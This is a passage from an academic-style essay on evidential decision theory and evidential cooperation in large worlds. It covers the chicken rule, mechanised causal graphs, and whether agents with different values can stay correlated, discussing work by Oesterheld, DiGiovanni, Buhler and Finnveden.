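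Game theorists have used both approaches. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player allows for a tiny chance of slipping, and Hájek mentions this as a case where players need probabilities for their own acts. If the players slip independently, the gap is zero. Spohn's dependency equilibria keep the players' acts matched as mutual refusal becomes rarer, so the gap remains 1. The second approach is natural for deterministic copies in identical rooms, because they would slip together. If two people merely think alike, a slip by one is probably not evidence that the other slipped.

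### The chicken rule

An agent that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do, which causes a further problem. Suppose it proves that it will comply. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so the agent can also prove both that it will lose a thousand units if it refuses and that it will gain a thousand if it refuses. It therefore can't use these proofs to work out what refusing would lead to.

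Researchers who study such agents have proposed a "chicken rule" to prevent this. Before comparing expected utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it will perform a particular act. If it finds one, it does something else. If it doesn't, it performs the act with the highest conditional expected utility. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because acting on the proof would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore always chooses by conditional expected utility, and no option is provably excluded.

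The rule resembles a contrarian who does the opposite of whatever anyone says she will do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's act will not always be predictable, even to someone who has full information about her and knows that she doesn't choose at random. The existence of contrarians might support this claim. This limit on prediction is weaker than Levi's, because it still allows anyone to have a probability for the act.

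The chicken rule helps an agent trade only with very close copies. It stops the agent from proving what it will do, but the agent can still be 99.9% sure. That near-certainty doesn't threaten a deal with an exact copy, because any doubt at all leaves a gap of 1. With a near copy that errs one time in ten, the gap would be less than 0.01. The rule also has a drawback, since an EDT agent that can't predict its own payment will pay the researcher in the blackmail case.

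### Decisions as evidence about decision rules

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a way to draw what an agent learns about itself by deciding. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, standing for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does given what it observes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's method of forecasting depends on this rule, so part of the graph looks like this:

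decision ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

An agent following EDT treats its decision as evidence about its rule, and so about the prediction and the payoff. An agent following CDT imagines setting the decision from outside, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision. The decision is then no longer evidence about the rule, and the agent takes both boxes.

If the agent already knows its rule, the rule is held fixed, and by the usual method of reading these graphs, this blocks the path from the decision to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same kind of blocking in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the chooser sees what the predictor did and EDT recommends taking both. If the prediction is a partner's act in a deal, the gap is then zero and the agent should refuse, which seems to be the result the metatickle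 theorist wanted.

However, MacDermott and colleagues usually assume that rules are deterministic. When an agent has nothing to observe, a deterministic rule is either "comply" or "refuse". An agent that knows its rule therefore knows its act, and the other act has a probability of zero. Its gap is then undefined rather than zero, even though the path is blocked, because there is no longer a comparison to make. If the rule is instead to comply with probability 0.9, the agent can know the rule and remain unsure of its act, and its gap is zero. The graph thus matches the illustration, in which certainty about the verdict makes the gap zero between near copies and undefined between exact ones.

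The same distinction affects where an agent should get its probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a follower of EDT could estimate them by watching similar agents face the same decision. If those agents were like the friendly and averse traders described earlier, it would find a gap of 0.64. But an agent that knows its own rule should look only at agents that share that rule, and among them the gap is zero.

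An agent can know its source code without knowing its policy. For example, a twin with a printout of its program may not yet know whether it will cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of this case. In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both agents' policies. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to its twin's, because if the code compiled differently, both policies would be different. EDT recommends cooperating on either graph.

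The two graphs give different results if the agent reads all of its code. In the physical graph, knowing the code blocks the path between the twins, so the agent should learn nothing more about its twin from its own act. In the logical graph, the path runs through the policy and stays open until the agent has worked out what the code does. The logical graph better describes an agent that has read its program but not finished running it. The physical graph fits a reasoner who immediately sees every consequence of the code, and Hájek said such a reasoner would have no need to deliberate.

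A trader might try to avoid all this by choosing a rule instead of an act. MacDermott and colleagues call one such theory updateless EDT. It evaluates each rule by the expected utility conditional on having that rule, without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and it recommends cooperating with a twin. But an agent that is certain of its rule gives every other rule a probability of zero, so the difficulty with acts also arises for rules. The trader could set aside its knowledge of its own rule too, but it would then be keeping the deal because of a correlation it could see only by ignoring something it knows.

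## Which partners stay correlated once each side knows its reasons

An exact copy stays correlated with an agent that knows its own motives, but it usually shares the agent's values too. The twins in the 1-and-4 deal have something to trade only because each cares about its own payoff. If two agents both want less suffering wherever it occurs, each already does what the other wants, and they have nothing to exchange. ECL therefore requires partners who reason enough like the agent to stay correlated with it but who want something different, and its defenders have to show that such partners can exist.

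### Acting for the same reason

Oesterheld proposes that if an agent does something only for a certain reason, its act is not evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. In his example, Anna wounds her right arm and bandages it. Because she knows she did this to stop the bleeding, her act is evidence only about people who are bleeding, and she doesn't conclude that people in general are likely to put bandages on things.

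An agent that complies with a deal because it accepts the argument for ECL therefore learns nothing about agents who reject that argument. Oesterheld imagines playing the donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can. Some might still answer C out of kindness, but they would do so whatever the agent answered, so the evidential gap is zero.

The principle excludes many potential partners, but it also explains how agents with different values could be correlated. The agent who wants to reduce suffering helps distant artists because doing so uses few of its resources and is evidence that others will help it. That reason doesn't depend on caring about suffering, so an art lover can act for exactly the same reason.

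Some reasons apply to fewer agents. Suppose an agent complies only because it can do almost nothing more for its own values. Its compliance is evidence about other agents with resources to spare, but much weaker evidence about agents for whom complying would be a real sacrifice. An agent that knows its reasons well can therefore lose some partners and keep others.

### Knowing what the partner chose

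Knowing the partner's choice weakens the case for cooperating more than knowing one's own reasons does. If the player at the post office completely trusts the forecast of eighteen defectors, she expects $2 from answering C and $7 from answering D. If the forecast were instead that all nineteen would cooperate, she would expect $38 from C and $43 from D, and D is better by the same $5 under any other forecast she completely trusts.

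The postal workers give everyone a forecast, so nearly everyone defects and the forecast comes true. Any one player would be glad to have the forecast if the others didn't, but when they all have it, they earn about $5 each instead of $38. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

Distant partners avoid this problem as long as nobody can predict them. But *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility that distant superintelligences already know everything about us, including what we do. Their own choices would then give them no evidence about ours. A human who knows nothing about them might still regard their choices as correlated with hers, but they would have no reason to help her in the hope that she would help them.

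People seem to cooperate more when they don't know what the other player has done. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had students play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes told them the other player's move before they chose. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. If the uninformed players had averaged what they would do in the two informed cases, they would have cooperated at most 16% of the time.

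We would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence about a choice they can't see. But the students may instead have failed to think through the two possibilities separately, or have wanted to give an unknown player the benefit of the doubt. The figures are evidence of how people behave, and a causal theorist can accept them all and still conclude that many of the students made a mistake.

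### Sharing a decision theory without sharing a procedure

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks people find these correlations in too many places. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023), he answers Nate Soares, who had argued that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. For example, tiny facial expressions might give an untrustworthy person away, so that others distrust the people who cheat.

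DiGiovanni replies with the tickle defense. Someone who is considering whether to cheat already knows a good deal about how trustworthy he is and knows that he is thinking about his expressions. Given this knowledge, cheating may be no further evidence that he looks untrustworthy. DiGiovanni treats a job interview similarly. A candidate who resolves in advance to be bold may become more confident and so impress the interviewer, but that is ordinary causation. If he hasn't resolved to be bold and notices that he is acting shyly, the fact that bold candidates tend to succeed doesn't mean he can cancel the impression he has already made by starting to act boldly.

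A trader can give up these examples without much loss, because the people in them respond to signs of character, like the partner who reads a questionnaire, and don't run the agent's decision procedure. It is harder for the trader to accept DiGiovanni's further point that two agents who both try to follow the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. EDT specifies how to use the probabilities *p* and *q*, but not how to arrive at them.

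He was writing about AIs that bargain with each other. He accepts that highly capable agents may converge on the same methods for many problems. In bargaining, however, the best method depends on whom an agent is likely to meet, and agents with different histories may have learned to expect different opponents. ECL has a similar difficulty, because whether complying is worthwhile depends on how many others comply and what they want.

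Such differences can add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a partner always chooses as the agent does if their procedures match in every relevant respect, and that otherwise their choices are unrelated. The gap is then the probability of a complete match. If the procedures have an independent 40% chance of matching in each of four relevant respects, the gap is about 0.026. With five, it is about 0.010. Neither gap is enough for a deal with one partner at the usual stakes, but either might be with a thousand, depending on what else the agent's compliance is evidence of.

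### The losses of like-minded agents

Some of the agents correlated with a trader share its values, and their compliance is bad news for it because they, like the trader, give up opportunities to promote those values. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a key reason to doubt that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too.

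Suppose an agent cares about its values everywhere, and there are 100 like-minded agents whose gap with it is 0.9. If it complies, it should expect 90 more of them to comply than if it refuses. Each agent that complies gives up 1 unit of what they all value, so the expected loss is 91 units, including the agent's own. There are also 1,000 potential partners with other values, each of whose compliance is worth 4 units to the agent.

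| Gap with partners who have other values | Expected gain from them | Total cost | Net value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 40 | 91 | −51 |
| **0.05** | 200 | 91 | 109 |

Complying is better when the gap exceeds about 0.023. An agent that added up its partners' contributions but left out the like-minded agents would comply at any gap above 0.00025, so it would make a bad deal in the first row.

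In general, let there be *N* partners with other values, each with a gap of *g*, and *n* like-minded agents, each with a gap of *h*. Complying is better when

b × N × g > c × (1 + n × h)

In a very large universe, the agent's own cost hardly matters, and the condition is approximately

g / h > (c × n) / (b × N)

With the numbers above, the gap with other partners has to be at least about one fortieth of the gap with like-minded agents. Making the universe a million times larger wouldn't change this, because it would add like-minded agents in the same proportion as partners. Large numbers can therefore make up for a correlation that is weak with all agents, but not for one that is weak only with the other partners.

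Treutlein's example with two equally common value systems leads to an inequality of this form. Each like-minded player who cooperates produces 2 units for the agent's values instead of 3, which costs the agent 1, and each of the others who cooperates brings it 2. Like-minded players always act alike, so with ten other players, half of them like-minded on average, cooperating is better when

2 × 5 × g > 1 + 5

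so the gap with players who have the other values must exceed 0.6. With a thousand others the threshold is 0.501, and no number of players brings it down to a half. The correlation across value systems therefore has to be strong in this example, because a cooperator produces only twice as much for the other values as it gives up for its own.

There may be many value systems, and some may be more common than others. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, notes that an agent can probably provide more total value when the agents it helps have more diverse values. In some models, this effect is strong enough to change whether a larger share of like-minded agents favours cooperating or defecting.

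### Why correlated agents might share their values

In a June 2023 essay, Jim Buhler argues that correlation and shared values go together. He thinks that two agents who accept suitable decision theories are correlated only if they also process information in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. When they meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. Similarly, two animals that look and behave the same usually have a common ancestor, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. Whatever made the agents think alike probably influenced their values too.

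To support this, Buhler asks whether Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to be correlated with her own choice before lunch or with that of a random believer in superrationality elsewhere in the universe. Almost everyone would pick Alice before lunch. But this compares her with only one stranger, and ECL relies on strangers being far more numerous. A thousand strangers with a gap of 0.01 each bring ten extra compliers in expectation, while one earlier Alice with a gap of 0.9 brings 0.9. Buhler's comparison supports the claim that *h* is larger than *g*, but not that it is larger by enough to outweigh the difference in numbers.

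He also argues that correlation is fragile. Alice might reach a different conclusion about ECL depending on her mood or on who told her about it, so even two versions of her on different days might not be correlated. This damages ECL less than it seems to, because it also weakens her correlation with like-minded agents. If both gaps in the second row of the table were a tenth as large, the partners would add 20 and the total loss would be 10, so Alice should still comply. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes weak correlations easy to overlook.

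His practical worry is more serious. Even if Alice has correlated partners with other values, she may have no idea what those values are. They would be the agents who happened to arrive at her way of reasoning, and they needn't be typical of agents who accept superrationality. If she relied on a survey of that wider group's values, she might help the wrong agents. Her partners have the same difficulty in helping her. Suppose their guesses are so poor that each one's compliance is worth 0.4 to her on average instead of 4. At a gap of 0.05, a thousand partners then bring her only 20, far less than the 91 she gives up by complying.

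Buhler accepts ECL in theory but concludes that, in practice, humans should act as they would without it. When he eventually published the essay, he added that he disagreed with some of it, or at least thought it needed more justification, and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

Oesterheld anticipated the objection that agents are correlated only with close copies of themselves, who would mostly share their values. He is sceptical of it because very different minds can follow the same decision theory. A follower of EDT can want almost anything and use all kinds of mechanisms to assign conditional probabilities.

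The first half of this reply helps the trader because nothing in EDT ties reasoning to values. Two chess players who want opposite results may still analyse a position in the same way. The second half makes the trader's position harder. If followers of EDT assign conditional probabilities in many different ways, they differ in the very respect that DiGiovanni thinks prevents a shared theory from being a shared procedure. Oesterheld's reply shows that correlated partners with different values are possible, but how common they are determines *N* and *g*.

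### A commitment that everyone could share

Agents with different values also have different options. One may be able to create art and another to relieve suffering, and it is unclear which of the first agent's acts corresponds to which of the second's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that their decisions could be correlated at a more abstract level. Each agent could commit to benefiting the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with in this way. They would all be making the same commitment, even if one carried it out by creating art and another by relieving suffering.

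The suggestion relies on three optimistic assumptions: that this commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, that agents can commit themselves, and that their situations are all reasonably similar when they decide whether to do so. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. The paper's best guess is that these differences reduce the value of ECL without eliminating it.

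An abstract commitment fits Oesterheld's principle about reasons well, because an agent's reason for making it need not mention the agent's own values or circumstances. It also partly answers DiGiovanni's objection, since agents who would disagree about many concrete choices might still agree on one general policy. But each agent has to arrive at that policy separately, and one that models the problem differently may never consider the commitment or may consider a different one.

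The commitment doesn't remove the losses of like-minded agents either. If they are more likely to make the commitment when the agent does, they will also give up opportunities to promote the values they share with it. The agent also has to identify "the agents with whom it cooperates" and learn what they want. Until it does, it has committed itself to an aim it doesn't know how to pursue. It could put off finding out, but the commitment is worth little to its partners unless it or its successors eventually do.

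### When partners disagree about the correlation

So far, both partners have agreed on the size of each gap. But a gap is a difference between two conditional credences, and two sensible agents may have different ones. Suppose one agent thinks that its partner will comply with probability 0.5 if it complies and 0.3 if it refuses. The gap is 0.2, so it refuses the 1-and-4 deal. Its partner, looking at the same facts from the other side, estimates those probabilities at 0.7 and 0.2. Its gap is 0.5, so it complies. The partner loses 1 and the agent gains 4.

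Experience usually brings people's probability estimates closer together. A forecaster who keeps predicting rain on dry days, for example, will eventually notice the error. Experience does less to correct an agent's credences conditional on its own choice, because the agent performs only one of the two acts. If the agent refuses, it can at best learn how its partner behaves in that case. It can't test its credence about what the partner does if the agent complies. Two agents could therefore be equally accurate about everything they can check and still disagree about the gap between the two conditional credences.

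In this sense, correlations between reasoners are more subjective than most probabilities. Each twin may know the other's code perfectly and be unsure only of what it computes. There is a fact about what both programs do, but there may be no fact about what one would have done if the other had produced a different output, since that is mathematically impossible. An agent that wrongly expects complying to turn out badly could keep refusing forever and never get evidence of its mistake.

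Agents might still converge indirectly, because they use the same general methods to think about acts they perform and acts they don't, and experience can improve those methods. Two agents who disagree could compare how well their methods predict other programs whose outputs they can check, and trust the better one. This assumes that a method good at predicting ordinary programs is also good at estimating correlations, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed. Complying at random now and then to see what happens would be a poor test of what the agents' shared reasoning leads to, because a random act doesn't result from that reasoning. In ECL, even this test is unavailable, because neither agent ever observes the other.

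Oesterheld's principle makes such disagreements matter more. If an agent complies because it estimates the gap at 0.05, its compliance is evidence about partners who make a similar estimate, but much weaker evidence about partners who estimate the gap at 0.001, even if they accept EDT and agree about the stakes. A reliable partner must therefore be similar enough to the agent to hold similar beliefs about how alike they are.

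### Paying for evidence about the gap

An agent unsure of the gap might want to investigate before it decides. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden examines when this makes sense for an EDT agent. He assumes that neither partner can predict or observe the other, so only similarity connects them.

In the simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, which is worthwhile if the gap exceeds one third. Each can first buy evidence that will show whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.1, which they consider equally likely. Without the evidence, the gap is 0.3 and sending the money has an expected value of −$0.10, so they should keep their money. If they buy the evidence and send the money only when the gap is 0.5, they gain $0.50 half the time, before subtracting the price of the evidence. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.25 each for it.

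This evidence can raise or lower the gap, but its expected value remains 0.3. The postal worker's forecast, however, reduces the gap to zero whatever its content. Finnveden shows that, under his assumptions, an agent shouldn't expect the correlation to shrink on average when it uses evidence that doesn't result from its own choice. The agent shouldn't include its own choice in the evidence, because once it holds that choice fixed, nobody else's choice can be correlated with it.

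The results are stranger when the correlation runs in only one direction. If people are in a circle and each has already seen what the neighbour on her left did, but not what the neighbour on her right did, her choice may be evidence about the right-hand neighbour but hardly any about the left-hand one. In a similar case, Finnveden supposes that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, with a gap of 0.5 each time and no correlation in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

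Alice should help Carol, because Carol's choice is evidence about hers, even though the correlation Alice sees is with Bob. If Alice sends the money to Carol, Bob will probably do the corresponding thing and send his to Alice, so she gains $0.50 on average. If she helps Bob instead, he will probably help Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice.

Now suppose that each gap of 0.5 reflects an even chance of a perfect correlation and no correlation at all, and that for $0.10 anyone can find out which it is for any link in the circle. If the agents first settle on complete policies, Alice's options compare as follows:

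| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| **Send $1 to Carol without checking** | $0.50 |
| **Check whether her own choice is evidence about Bob's, and send only if it is** | $0.15 |
| **Check whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and send only if it is** | $0.90 |

The second policy is poor because Bob is likely to adopt it too. He would then help Alice only if his choice turned out to be evidence about Carol's, which doesn't matter to Alice. Under the third policy, Bob helps Alice whenever her choice is evidence about his, and those are the only cases in which her policy affects what she should expect from him. Finnveden calls the conclusion wild and admits to being puzzled by it. The oddity disappears in symmetrical cases, because evidence that Alice's choice is correlated with Bob's is also evidence that his is correlated with hers.

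An agent can't gain partners just by creating a successor that is correlated with them. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each build a program, and each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a program that always defects or one that follows a version of EDT. She thinks there is an even chance that Bob will build the second kind, and two programs of that kind would almost certainly act alike. If she built one, it would cooperate, since it would expect $5 in return for $1. But Alice's own choice of program is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his program does, so she builds the one that defects and saves $1. Under EDT, the correlations that matter are those the agent has when it makes its choice, not those its successor would have later.

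Finnveden distinguishes two kinds of evidence about a gap. The first is ordinary evidence about which algorithm Bob uses, when Alice already knows how strongly her choice is correlated with each algorithm. Finnveden's calculations apply directly to this kind. The second kind matters when Alice knows both algorithms but is unsure what conditional probabilities she ought to assign. The evidence is then the opinion she would hold after further reflection. Finnveden expects this kind to raise all sorts of strange problems, and partners would find disagreements about it the hardest to settle. If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a test will reveal a strong correlation and Bob thinks the chance is 50%, they can run the test. But if they disagree about what its result would mean, they could run it and still disagree about whether to keep the deal.
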